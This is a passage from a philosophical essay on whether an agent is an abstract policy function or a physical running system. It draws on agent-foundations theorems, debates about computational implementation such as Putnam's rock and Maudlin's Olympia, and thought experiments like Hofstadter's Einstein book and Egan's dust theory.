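The proof works by giving the policy either-or goals and inferring the environment's probabilities from its choices. In an invented example, a robot faces a door that opens on 70% of pushes. It can achieve its goal either by pressing a left button and then seeing at most *k* openings in ten pushes, or by pressing a right button and then seeing more than *k*. A competent policy chooses the right button when *k* is 6, because that succeeds 65% of the time, and switches to the left button when *k* is 7, because that succeeds 62% of the time. Someone who sees the policy switch between 6 and 7 can infer that the door opens on about 70% of pushes.

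Richens and colleagues' algorithm recovers a model of the environment from the policy alone, so nobody has to carry out the policy's actions. The probabilities of success in their definition of an agent can also be calculated without anyone acting in the environment, by multiplying the policy's probabilities by the environment's. Someone does have to compute the policy's outputs to recover the model, but the theorem is true of the policy even if nobody does. The team computed them in an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the trained policies handled deeper goals, even though every policy failed completely at some goals.

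Richens and colleagues also prove that some policies contain no such information. A policy that has to achieve only goals about the next state can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities, because the same policy can be optimal whatever those probabilities are. So two functions can differ in something as substantial as whether they encode a model of the world, even if neither is run.

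*General Agents Contain World Models* shows that a general agent's policy encodes a world model. It does not show that anything uses the model to plan, and it makes no claim about what an agent "knows". The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and follows a deterministic policy. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result beyond those conditions.

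They write that a general agent "must have learned" a predictive model, but learning requires more than a function, because a function has no past. The theorem would hold just as well for a policy assembled by throwing dice, or one that nobody has ever written down. The conclusion about learning applies to a system that got its policy through training. That premise about a physical history isn't part of the mathematics, but it's reasonable, since nobody expects to get a competent policy from dice.

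A second result concerns the order of events within a single step. Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, describes a deterministic agent with memory as a pair of functions. One of them, π, picks an action from the current memory *m*. The other, *U*, updates the memory using the old memory, the action, and the observation *o* that follows. Wilson combines the two:

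$$w(m, o) = \big(U(m, \pi(m), o),\ \pi(m)\big)$$

For a thermostat that stores its last reading and switches at 20°C, *w*(18, 19) = (19, on). The stored 18 leads to "on", and the new reading of 19 replaces it.

Not every function from a memory and an observation to a new memory and an action describes a possible agent, because the action must not depend on a later observation. Suppose a device turns a heater on if the next reading will be warm and off if it will be cold. In a room where heating produces a warm reading and no heating produces a cold one, the heater could consistently be on with a warm reading or off with a cold one. If the heater is wired as a cooler, neither setting is consistent with the device's rule. The definition of *process functions*, a concept from the foundations of physics, excludes such devices by requiring exactly one consistent observation for every memory state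 and every way the environment might respond. Wilson proves that one-input process functions match deterministic policies with memory one to one, if policies that behave alike in every environment count as the same.

So even "act first, observe afterwards" can appear as a property of a function. One might have thought that only running could supply that.

But Wilson's paper also contains functions that seem hard to run. When several agents act together, a process function can leave them without any definite order in which to act. In one example, read as a joint policy for three robots, robot 1 outputs a 1 only if robot 3 observes a 1 and robot 2 observes a 0. Robot 2 depends in the same way on robots 1 and 3, and robot 3 on robots 2 and 1. Each robot's observation depends on its own action, so each has to wait for the other two. Yet the equations always have exactly one solution. Wilson also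 finds a task on which some policy without a definite order earns more reward than any policy with one. That reward is mathematically well defined, but three robots taking turns couldn't earn it, because none of them could go first.

### Does this answer the type-error charge?

Max H objected that a function is the wrong kind of thing to be an agent. Theorems of this sort neither support nor refute that objection. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, we can replace "agent" with "policy that achieves goals up to depth *n* with failure rate at most δ" without changing the proof, because the proof never uses the premise that the policy is an agent. For the same reason, Max H's objection doesn't identify a mistake in the proof.

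The comparison with computation counts against treating a function as an agent, although a defender of the functional definition might cite it in support. People had only a rough idea of computation until Alan Turing and others defined it in the 1930s, and their definitions caught on because they were so fruitful. The defender might argue that mathematicians sometimes discover what a vague word was about, and that perhaps agency will turn out to be a property of functions in the same way. But the theory of computation describes which functions a computer can compute, and nobody infers from it that a function is a computer.

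The theorems show that much of what interests people about agents belongs to the function. We can learn far more about how competent a system would be, or what its choices reveal about its surroundings, from its policy than from the fact that it is switched on. The policy is therefore an exceptionally rich description of an agent, but a theorem about π applies to a robot only if the robot implements π.

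### Agents inside their environments

All of these theories assume that a function is on one side of a boundary and the environment is on the other, and that only percepts and actions cross it. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anything in the real world fits this description. They compare Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees only the screen and affects the game only through the controller, so to him the game is a function from button presses to pixels.

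AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", because in the theory they are made of different stuff from their environment. Embedded agents like Emmy are smaller than their environment and made of the same kind of parts. They can reason about and change themselves, and they "do not have well-defined i/o channels".

The word "choose" is also harder to apply to Emmy. Alexei can compare the results of different button presses by evaluating the game at each one. Emmy will take only one action, and which one she takes is a fact about the world that contains her. If she is certain that she won't take some action, its probability is zero, and the standard formula for how likely each outcome would be if she took it divides zero by zero.

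In Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, a program can take either $5 or $10, and the world pays out whatever it takes. The program has its own source code and the world's. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5 the payoff is *x*, and if I take $10 the payoff is *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, with enough time to search, it takes the $5.

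The program goes wrong because it can prove the statement "if I take 5 the payoff is 5, and if I take 10 the payoff is 0". Suppose the statement had a proof. The program would find it and take the 5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and the program takes the $5 instead of the $10.

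Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody can yet explain what optimisation is for an embedded agent "without making major type errors". They object to treating the environment as a function, much as Max H objects to treating the agent as one.

Their objection causes trouble for him too, though they may seem to be on his side because Emmy is a physical thing among other physical things. His idea of a system connected to inputs and outputs assumes that one can tell which events are the inputs and outputs. The chip in a thermostat gives off a little heat as it works. That heat affects the room, and some of it reaches the thermometer and becomes part of a reading, yet it isn't in the function's list of outputs. An engineer can ignore this in a thermostat, but can ignore much less in a system that can open its own case or rewrite its own program.

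*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, which builds a formal model on such a boundary, concedes that these boundaries "are part of the map, not the territory". It adds that learning this probably won't stop anyone from acting, since people went on acting after they found out that they were made of atoms. This seems right, and it suggests a modest reading of "connected to inputs and outputs", in which the inputs and outputs are the interactions with the world that a given description picks out. A system can affect the world in other ways and still run the policy that the description gives.

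Recent theories try to treat the agent as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes AIXI-like agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis covers a whole "universe" that includes the agent and how it learns. An agent can therefore be uncertain about itself and treat its own behaviour as evidence about similar agents. But it still predicts a sequence of actions and percepts, so the theory keeps the action and percept channels even though it no longer separates the agent from the world.

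*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the environment as a computation powerful enough to simulate any algorithm. The environment simulates the agent, and changes in the environment's state carry out each step of the agent's program. This agent is closer to a running system than a bare function is, because it depends on something that executes it. The paper measures what the agent can do by its input-output behaviour, represented as a finite string. Such a string can record what happened in a run, whereas a function also covers all the histories that never occurred.

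### An unchanging algorithm

Another criticism of the agent model is that it assumes an unchanging algorithm, with a policy that stays the same while the environment changes from step to step. Much of the theory relies on this assumption. For example, inverse reinforcement learning infers a system's goal from its actions, and almost any goals would fit if the goal could change at every step. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan make the related criticism that their field treats learning as finding a solution rather than as adaptation.

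A theorist can answer part of the complaint by using whole histories as inputs. A thermostat that learns its owner's habits changes its rule from month to month, but one function from histories to settings can cover every month, because the history includes the experience that caused each change. In this sense, a learning system can have an unchanging agent function.

This doesn't help with changes that arrive by another route. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring built a framework around them, partly because AIXI can't modify itself. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes it, the environment computes the agent, and at every time step it may produce a new agent program and new hardware to run it on. The framework has no separate observations, because whatever the world does to the agent shows up in the next version of the agent. The central quantity is the probability that the environment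 produces a particular next agent, given all the earlier ones:

$$\rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})$$

Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight into ρ", and having that insight would amount to knowing how the universe works. They also have to limit the length of the first agent, π₁, because the best one might otherwise be infinitely long. π₁ is therefore a program, even though π usually denotes a function.

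If each π is a different agent, an agent in this framework may last only one step. If the agent is whatever persists through the changes, it can't be any one program or the hardware, since the environment may replace either. The framework doesn't settle which description is correct. It does show that keeping one policy in force from one moment to the next depends on the physical world and can fail.

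A thermostat can fail in this way. Suppose stray radiation flips one bit in its memory and changes the threshold from 20 to 52. At 25°C it now turns the heater on, while an undamaged thermostat with the same history of readings leaves its heater off. No function from readings to settings can describe both thermostats. The original function still pairs 25 with "off", but it no longer describes the damaged thermostat.

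## What makes a physical process the running of one policy and not another?

It seems obvious that a thermostat stops running its old policy when radiation changes its threshold from 20 to 52. This assumes that there is a fact about which policy a piece of hardware runs, and anyone who thinks that only running systems can be agents needs such facts. "Implementation" is philosophers' term for the relation between a physical process and the computation it carries out, and some have argued that almost any object implements almost any computation.

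### Walls, rocks and clocks

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, starts from the fact that people can build computers out of nearly anything, since anything they can treat as 0s and 1s will do. He infers that "the wall behind my back is right now implementing the Wordstar program", an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He repeated the claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, calls this reasoning "somewhat loose" and notes that Searle gives no proof.

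In *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, Wiggershaus cites Newman's 1928 objection that, given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that fit any structure. If "same structure" means only that such relations can be defined, a wall with enough parts has the same structure as any policy.

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, restates the proof before criticising it. Putnam takes an ordinary object, such as a rock, and assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. To show that the rock implements a machine that alternates between states A and B for seven minutes, we label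 the rock's conditions in successive minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇. We then define *a* as "*s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" and *b* as "*s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆". The rock goes through *abababa*, which matches the machine's ABABABA. The same method works for other objects and other sequences.

It also works for a clock and a thermostat. Let *c*₁ to *c*₄ be the positions of a clock's hands in four successive minutes, and pair them with the first four steps of the thermostat's run:

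| Time | Clock | Thermostat's actual run | Its run if the room had started at 25°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *c*₁ | 18, on | 25, off |
| 12:01 | *c*₂ | 19, on | 24, off |
| 12:02 | *c*₃ | 20, off | 23, off |
| 12:03 | *c*₄ | 19, on | 22, off |

The clock fits the actual run perfectly. The step (19, on) occurs twice, so it corresponds to "*c*₂ or *c*₄", as in Putnam's construction.

But if the room had been at 25°C at noon, the thermostat would have kept the heater off. The clock's hands would have gone through the same four positions, and under this pairing *c*₁ would still have meant "18, on".

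Someone could draw up a new pairing for the warmer room, with *c*₁ standing for (25, off), but she would have to read the thermometer and apply the thermostat's rule herself. The clock would contribute only a series of different positions. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, uses computational complexity, the study of how much work a computation takes, to argue that such thought experiments fail.

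### What the system would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock reproduces only the trace of one run. To implement an automaton, a system must have a causal structure that mirrors all of the automaton's rules, including those that never come up. For an automaton with inputs and outputs, each rule has the form:

$$(I, S) \to (S', O)$$

Each rule of the automaton specifies that input *I* in state *S* leads to a new state *S*′ and an output *O*. A physical system implements the automaton if some mapping *f* pairs its physical states, inputs and outputs with the formal ones in a way that preserves every rule. For each rule, if the system were in a physical state paired with *S* and received an input paired with *I*, this would cause it to enter a state paired with *S*′ and produce an output paired with *O*.

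The thermostat with two thresholds has one rule for 20°C with the heater on and another for 20°C with it off. To run that policy, a device has to satisfy both rules, even on a day when the room reaches 20°C only once. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes the same point with multiplication. A system that matches "3 × 3 = 9" once is multiplying only if it would also have given the right answers for other inputs.

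Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. Its states don't reliably follow one another, since a slightly different environment would have put it in a different state. And nothing in the rock corresponds to the rules that the run didn't use.

Chalmers then shows that both failures are easy to repair for automata without inputs. A clock goes through its states reliably, and adding a dial, a part that stays where it is set, takes care of the unused rules. If we treat the thermostat and its room as one closed system, the temperature is part of the state and nothing comes in from outside. We can then pair the clock's positions with the run that starts at 18°C when the dial is at 1, and with the run that starts at 23°C when it is at 2. With enough dial positions and a clock that never runs out of new states, every state of the closed system has a counterpart that would lead to the right successor.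 Chalmers proves that a system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, including its counterfactual transitions.

He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe anything interesting. Each of their states has only one possible successor, whereas an input lets the same state lead to different successors. If somebody opens a window at 12:02 and the reading drops to 10, the thermostat's output changes, but the clock and the dial carry on as before. A system needs inputs to run a policy, so the clock-and-dial trick doesn't work for policies.

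### What fixed inputs and outputs settle

Putnam accepted that nobody can pair real inputs and outputs with formal ones at will, but he claimed that a system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour, whatever the automaton's internal states. Chalmers finds this nearly true. The only other things the system needs are a dial and a record of its inputs, such as a list of marks.

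His example involves two machines that output 0 whatever number they receive. The first does nothing else, while the second tests whether the number is prime before it outputs 0. Suppose we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine. After the inputs 4, 7 and 9, its record is in a state that no other sequence produces, so we can pair that state with the one the prime-tester would reach after the same inputs. If we do this for every sequence, the first machine satisfies all the prime-tester's rules, even though it never divides one number by another.

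This is troubling for anyone who thinks that minds depend on internal computations, because it makes those computations depend on little more than outward behaviour. It is much less troubling for a claim about policies, because the two machines have the same policy, which is to output 0 after every history of inputs. Once we have fixed a system's input and output channels and know what it would output after every history, we know which policy it runs. We may still not know which program it runs, and so whether it calculates its answers or looks them up. Fixing the channels is therefore enough to identify a policy, but not enough for a definition of agency that mentions planning or anything else inside the system.

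Chalmers constrains the system's internal workings by proposing automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and its next value must depend on the other components as the automaton specifies. In a computer, for instance, changing only one memory cell must have the corresponding effects. A false implementation built from a list of inputs could meet these conditions only if every component recorded the previous value of every other component. With three components, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start.

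Chalmers admits that such a monster, if it could exist, would still pass his test, and he thinks it should fail. His test may also be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory, so a component doesn't always stay in one region. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that Sutter and colleagues have derived an even stronger triviality result. If the translation between physical and computational states can be as complicated as one likes, a system can apparently meet every condition about what would have happened if things had been different and still not be a convincing implementation. It is still unsettled what makes a system run one program rather than another with the same behaviour.

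Another question is what determines the channels. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) discusses a physical gate that computes AND under one mapping and OR under another. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If "high" means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND. If "low" means 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which is OR. *From Maps to Metabolism* concludes that what a system computes always depends on an observer's mapping.

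*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), which defends the opposite view, grants that symbols assigned from outside are relative to an observer. But renaming the voltages in a system doesn't change which voltages cause which others, and in a thermostat the high voltage heats the room whatever anyone calls it. Searle himself says that we define thermostats and carburettors by their physical effects but computers by an assignment of 0s and 1s, and that this is why nobody claims to make carburettors out of pigeons. By this distinction, a policy whose actions are physical effects belongs with the thermostat. If its actions are moves in a simulated maze, what counts as a move is more open to dispute.

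Real channels also restrict timing. Maudlin (1989) points out in *Computation and Consciousness* that a machine's computational description stays the same if it takes one step every thousand years and spends the other 999 disassembled. A thermostat that ran this way would give the right output for each reading it took, but it would act too rarely to keep the house warm.

### Recordings and idle parts

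A recording shows the difference between a trace and a policy. Suppose a device stores the thermostat's four commands (on, on, off, on) and plays them back to the heater the next day. If the room starts at 18°C, everything happens as before. If it starts at 25°C, the device still turns the heater on, and the room goes to 26, 27 and back to 26°C.

The replay runs a different policy. Its function pairs every history of one, two or four readings with "on" and every history of three with "off". The two policies give the same outputs for the histories that came up on the first day and different outputs for many others. Chalmers similarly says that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he did without being a cognitive system, because it could follow only one sequence.

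Maudlin argues against the theory that a system is conscious because it runs the right program. He imagines Klara, a clockwork machine that runs such a program and stores its data in a row of water troughs, where full and empty stand for 1 and 0. He then imagines something much like a replay, in which an arm moves along the troughs and fills or empties each one exactly as Klara did on one run. The arm does this regardless of what the troughs contain, so by itself it isn't running the program.

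Next Maudlin attaches a float to each trough and runs a chain from each float to a wooden block that jams the gears of a motionless copy of Klara. If a trough's contents ever differ from those in the original run, its float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over. He calls the whole machine Olympia. It would respond correctly to any data, so it runs the program. But when the data are the same as in the original run, the arm just goes along the row, and the floats and copies stay still.

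We can now put a second piece of metal between the gears of every copy, where it touches nothing. If a chain pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal. Olympia therefore no longer runs the program, although the arm moves exactly as before and nothing ever touches the metal. The theory implies that Olympia was conscious on the first run and need not be on the second. Maudlin finds this incredible because he thinks a system's experience at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

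A thermostat can also be built like Olympia. We can do this by adding two parts to the replay device: an ordinary thermostat chip, switched off, and a circuit that compares each reading with the recorded one. The first time they differ, or when the recording ends, the circuit switches on the chip, which takes over. This device gives the heater the right command after every possible history, so it runs the original policy π. On a day that repeats the recorded one, the chip does nothing for the first four minutes. If somebody cuts the wire that would have switched the chip on, the same events happen in those four minutes, but the device no longer runs π.

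Maudlin's Olympia argument seems a weak objection to using counterfactuals to identify policies. Most of a policy concerns readings that don't occur on a given day, so what matters is what a device would do, and idle parts often affect that. A car with a spare tyre is better prepared for a puncture than one without, even on a trip with no punctures. Maudlin accepts that the pieces of metal change Olympia's dispositions. He also says that intelligence seems to depend on dispositions more than consciousness does, so his argument may threaten a computational theory of intelligence less than one of consciousness.

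His follow-up is harder to dismiss, though. We see intelligence in particular acts, and it would be odd if Olympia solved a problem intelligently with the metal out and stupidly with it in, while doing the same thing both times. Similarly, we might ask whether the device turned the heater on at noon because the room was cold. It is odd for the answer to depend on a wire that carried no current.

One possible solution is to distinguish two meanings of "running." *Conscious Computations*, a reply to Maudlin, says that he confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. One could then say that cutting the wire changes which algorithm the device has but not which computation it performed at noon.

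A different answer comes from Maudlin's closing suggestion that a program's counterfactual structure should rest on the physical activity in the system and not on idle machinery. In an ordinary thermostat, the voltage from the thermometer passes through the chip and determines what the heater does. In the replay device, the command at noon comes from the recording, whether or not the wire is intact. If acting on an observation requires an active causal path from the observation to the output, the replay device was not acting on its readings at noon in either case.

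This requirement seems reasonable for agents, since an agent is supposed to act on what it receives. But it makes the verdict depend on engineering details. If the comparison circuit had to release each recorded command after finding a match, the reading would help cause the output.

Requiring an active path from the room to the output also rules out the clock, because the room's temperature never affects the clock's hands in the relevant way. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues against Chalmers that, over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. So anyone who drops the counterfactual requirement because of Olympia, and asks only for the right sequence of states, has to accept that the clock runs the policy.

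### Does implementation need a user?

Searle concedes that a stricter definition with causal conditions could probably stop the wall from implementing everything. He thinks a deeper problem would remain, because being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property like mass, and something counts as a symbol only to someone who treats it as one.

Some recent theories of computation include the people who use or build the system. Wiggershaus proposes that people use physical systems as tools for reasoning and assign them both a mathematical function and a purpose. Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and says that hardware we have designed and built computes in a pragmatic sense. Both views fit pocket calculators well.

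A definition of agency can't rely on a user or a designer to determine which policy a system runs. If an agent must run a policy, and running a policy requires a user, then every agent needs another agent to use it. A designer may be able to determine which policy a thermostat runs, but nobody designed the first animals that moved towards food. A defender of such a definition could reply that animals don't run policies in the sense that calculators run programs, but then running a policy in that sense would not be what makes something an agent.

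*Computation in Context* (2024) takes the milder view that a system implements a computational model only relative to some way of regarding the system, and that context determines which way is relevant. This needn't lead to a regress. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, even if nobody is watching. Similarly, the gate computes AND relative to one labelling and OR relative to the other, whoever does the labelling. Chalmers accepts something similar when he says that one machine may implement several automata and that observers can choose which to talk about, though they can't choose whether the machine implements a given one.

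It may be a mistake to wait for a perfect definition of implementation. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats implementation as a basic concept, and points out that attempts to define "cause" and "person" in simpler terms have also failed.

### Which policy is the damaged thermostat running?

Even with the channels fixed, saying which policy a thermostat runs takes some judgement. Its intended policy gives "off" at 500°C, but its chip would have melted by then. If a thermostat had to match its intended policy at every temperature, no thermostat would count as running it. We therefore have to say which conditions count as normal. Chalmers leaves open whether his own criteria for implementation should exclude extraordinary circumstances.

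Faults also make it unclear which policy a system is running. By Chalmers's standard, the radiation-damaged thermostat now runs a different policy flawlessly. Its owner will say that it runs the old policy badly, because she is comparing it with what its designers meant it to do. Both descriptions imply the same behavior at every temperature, and either is fine as long as nobody switches between them mid-argument.

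So if agency consists in running a policy, it is partly a matter of interpretation, but only in that we choose the channels, the normal conditions and the standard for errors. Once we have made those choices, the hardware determines that the thermostat runs π and the clock doesn't. That claim is about as objective as the claim that a glass is fragile, which also depends on how hard a knock we have in mind.

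That is enough for the claim that only a running system can be an agent, but it doesn't make running a policy rare. Even a stone runs a simple policy if we treat the heat it absorbs as its input and the heat it gives off as its output. Shagrir observes that rocks, stomachs and hurricanes all implement some formal structure without computing anything.

The remaining looseness is a more serious problem for theories that need a single answer to which function a physical system computes. The philosopher William MacAskill has raised this problem against functional decision theory, which treats an abstract function as the thing that decides. Without any causal conditions, as in "dust theory", even scattered dust contains every possible mind.

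## Can a mind that is written down but never run be an agent?

Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain" is about a book that records every neuron in Albert Einstein's brain. To talk to Einstein, a reader works out by hand how the neurons would respond to her question until she has his reply. The dialogue appears in *The Mind's I* (1981), which Hofstadter edited with Daniel Dennett.

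Until somebody starts computing, the book is a complete description of a mind that nothing is running. It is far more detailed than a thermostat's two lines of code, so it is a good test of whether enough detail can make up for not running.

### From the closed book to a conversation

Suppose a book describes Einstein's brain, with each page giving one neuron's current state, its connections and a rule for when it fires. The book's contents and a question together determine what Einstein would reply.

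The book determines that reply, but nobody produces it while the book is closed, just as 7,919 × 6,841 was 54,173,879 before anyone did the multiplication. The closed book does have physical effects, such as pressing on its shelf, but none of them is a reply.

Now suppose a neurologist opens the book to check what neuron 40,000 connects to. She is acting, but she is only using the book as she would a street map, and looking up a connection doesn't run the mind the book describes.

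A written mind becomes part of a running system once a reader starts computing its reply to a question. She converts the sounds of the question into activity in the neurons for hearing, calculates which neurons fire next, writes down the new states, and repeats the procedure from there until the neurons that control speech give her the words of a reply. What she writes at each step depends on what she wrote at the previous one. The reader is the system's architecture, and her pencil marks are its memory. At one neuron a minute, she would take about 164,000 years to update the whole brain once. If each update covers a thousandth of a second, one second of Einstein's thinking would take 164 million years.

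So if anything acts as Einstein would, it is the reader and the book together, once she starts computing. The reader also acts in her own right. She writes "Ja", perhaps without understanding the word or the question it answers. If she makes up a reply, it is hers alone, but if she follows the rules, its content comes from the simulated neurons, and a visitor who wanted a different answer would have to persuade Einstein rather than her.

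Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs", in the same anthology, describes a similar set-up, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Searle uses it to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. His argument doesn't support the view that the closed book is an agent, because the man is running the program.

These stages are about acting. Whether the closed book is conscious or has moral standing, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake, are separate questions. A completely paralysed patient may be in pain, and her pain matters even though she can't do anything about it. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, but hardly anyone thinks it feels cold. The best-known arguments that a mind doesn't need to run are mainly about consciousness, so they need extra steps to reach a conclusion about agency.

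### The case that running adds nothing

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), imagines a simulated person in a simulated world inside a computer. The computer could run slowly or intermittently, or store its numbers as Roman numerals, and the person would notice no difference. An outsider would need a more elaborate decoder to see what was going on. Moravec finds no obvious point at which a decoding becomes too elaborate to count, since a translation that is impractical today may be easy for someone cleverer. He therefore accepts every decoding that is mathematically possible.

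A large enough lookup table can translate anything into anything. For example, a clock simulates a whole world if one has a table that pairs each tick with a description of that world. The clock is then unnecessary, because one can read the table at any pace.

With nothing left to do the simulating, Moravec asks in what sense the simulated world exists. He gives a Platonic answer, that the abstract relationships that make up a mind exist by themselves, and a brain, a robot or a book is "just a way of peeking at them". *Existence as Ascription* likewise treats interpretation as the link between a machine stepping through its states and the experience of a mind inside it.

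Anyone who accepts causal conditions on implementation will disagree with Moravec about the clock. His own essay also suggests a reason for doubt. He describes a library of all possible books, shelved alphabetically, where a visitor finds a book by choosing its letters one after another. This takes as much effort as writing the book, so the library "has no information of its own to contribute". Neither does the clock. Moravec would agree, but he thinks the characters in the library's books can appreciate their own existence anyway. His conclusion therefore rests on his Platonism. Without it, the clock's irrelevance looks more like a sign that the decoding rule was too permissive.

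Moravec does consider agency when he asks whether being able to poke a finger into a live simulation makes it different from a book. He replies that books can be interactive too, since some textbooks send students to different pages depending on their answers. Mathematically, he says, a robot or a human is a compact encoding of such a script, with responses for all possible input histories. So he finds the soul in something very like a policy. But the textbook relies on a student to carry out its instructions.

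Moravec's account of choice has a similar gap. He writes that we each thread our way through a maze of possible worlds and select the one we must then live in, while equally real versions of ourselves live in the others. But if some version of us takes every path, it is hard to see what there is to select. He attributes our single threads of experience to a "mysterious contrivance" of physical law and conscious interpretation, so even he seems to think the maze alone can't explain them.

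Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) presents a similar view. Paul Durham runs a simulation of himself, called a Copy, with its moments computed out of order, and the Copy notices no difference. Durham concludes that if order doesn't matter, the states of a mind could be scattered through the universe like dust, with no computer connecting them, and every possible mind would already exist somewhere in that dust.

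In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, Egan admits a problem with the experiment. In the novel, the computer jumps ahead ten seconds and then fills in the gap backwards, but it almost certainly couldn't find the later state without computing thousands of states in between. Egan suggests that it could compute those first in some obscure encoding. But then the states have already followed one another in the normal order, and the Copy's experience might belong to that first pass, with the backwards pass only reproducing the results. Egan agrees that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy ends up in the same mental state however the computer gets there.

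Greg Egan doesn't take his own dust theory very seriously, although he hasn't heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He doubts it because the world is orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, those with chaos around the observers would outnumber those with uniform laws by billions to one. Moravec's possible answer is that we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest universes that can contain us. But this dispute is about which experiences we should expect to have, and neither side has shown that a scattered mind could do anything.

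A reply in *getting over dust theory*, a LessWrong discussion, is more relevant to agency. The commenter points out that nobody can interact with a mind whose states are scattered throughout space and time. Even reversing the order of the states would prevent interaction, because two observers with opposite directions of time would each find that the other didn't remember their past meetings. Dust minds might still feel something, and a believer could say that they act on dust surroundings of their own. We would then need to know whether anything in the dust affects anything else.

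The physicist Max Tegmark proposes that every mathematical structure exists and that our universe is one of them. This implies more directly that a mind can exist without anybody running it. A cube has twelve edges without anybody computing them, and on his view a structure that contains a talking Einstein doesn't need a computer to exist either.

Even if Tegmark is right, the agent is the Einstein in the structure that the book describes, not the book itself, and burning the book would not affect him. Moravec's Platonism has the same consequence. Neither view implies that a policy is an agent. At most, they imply that the inhabitants of abstract worlds are agents. A structure that contains Einstein must also contain a world for him to live in and something that serves as time, whereas a thermostat's policy does not contain the room the thermostat is in.

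### "A worldline in Tegmark V"

One definition of an agent from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, is "a worldline in Tegmark V". In relativity, a worldline is an object's complete path through space and time, and the path itself doesn't move. If a thermostat hangs on a wall for ten years, its worldline is ten years long, and each time it switches the heater on or off is a point along that line.

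Tegmark sorted possible universes into four levels, the last of which contains all mathematical structures. Others have added a Level V, which includes inconsistent worlds, such as ones in which 1 + 1 = 3. Such worlds can matter because an agent that reasons about its own source code may have to ask what would follow if the program gave an output that, mathematically, it can't give. The five-and-ten problem is an example of this reasoning going badly wrong.

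In this definition, an agent is roughly a path through possible and impossible worlds. Equations expressing the agent's preferences determine the path, much as equations expressing laws of nature determine a worldline in physics. The picture is suggestive, but nobody could use it to test whether a given thermostat is an agent.

Although a worldline never changes, it has one action at each point, in order, so it resembles a run much more than a policy. The definition therefore gives less support than it may seem to for the view that a static object can be an agent.

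Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a theory in agent foundations of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that may contain it. According to a commenter on the LessWrong question *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, a program counts as another agent in this theory only if the universe is "running" it and it scores highly on a certain measure. The theory defines "running" in terms of an agent's beliefs, but the commenter expects that different agents in the same universe could agree on which programs are running.

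### Does a run change in a block universe?

Worldlines also suggest an awkward objection to the distinction between running and being written down. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening now. Many physicists and philosophers infer that no moment is special, and that the universe is a four-dimensional block in which past, present and future are equally real. On this view, minutes 0 and 4 of the thermostat's run both exist, a short distance apart in time, like two pages of a book. The block can't change, because it includes all times.

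On this view, a run is as static as a description, so anyone who denies that Einstein's book can be an agent because it is static would also have to deny that Einstein could be one.

Things in a block universe still change in the ordinary sense. A kettle changes if it is cold at noon and hot at five past, and the block contains both facts. But this doesn't explain why a difference between two times should matter more than a difference between two pages.

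The objection to calling a written-down mind an agent should not be that it doesn't change. A stone arch doesn't move, but its stones hold one another up, and if one were missing the others would fall. An architect's drawing of the arch doesn't move either, but no line in it holds up any other line. So two unchanging things can differ in whether their parts depend on one another.

In a block universe, one event in a run can still cause another. The reading of 18 at minute 0 caused the heater to come on, and the heat caused the reading of 19 at minute 1. These relations between parts of the block hold whether or not time really passes. The closed book specifies what would follow if neuron 12 fired, but no firing in the book makes anything else happen. The argument that a function can't be an agent also holds in a block universe, because it requires actions to have times and effects, and events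 in a block have both.

Egan says that, in the dust theory, there is "nothing more to causality than the correlations between states". This is his reply to people who insist that a mind's states must cause one another. Some philosophers hold similar views about causation in general.

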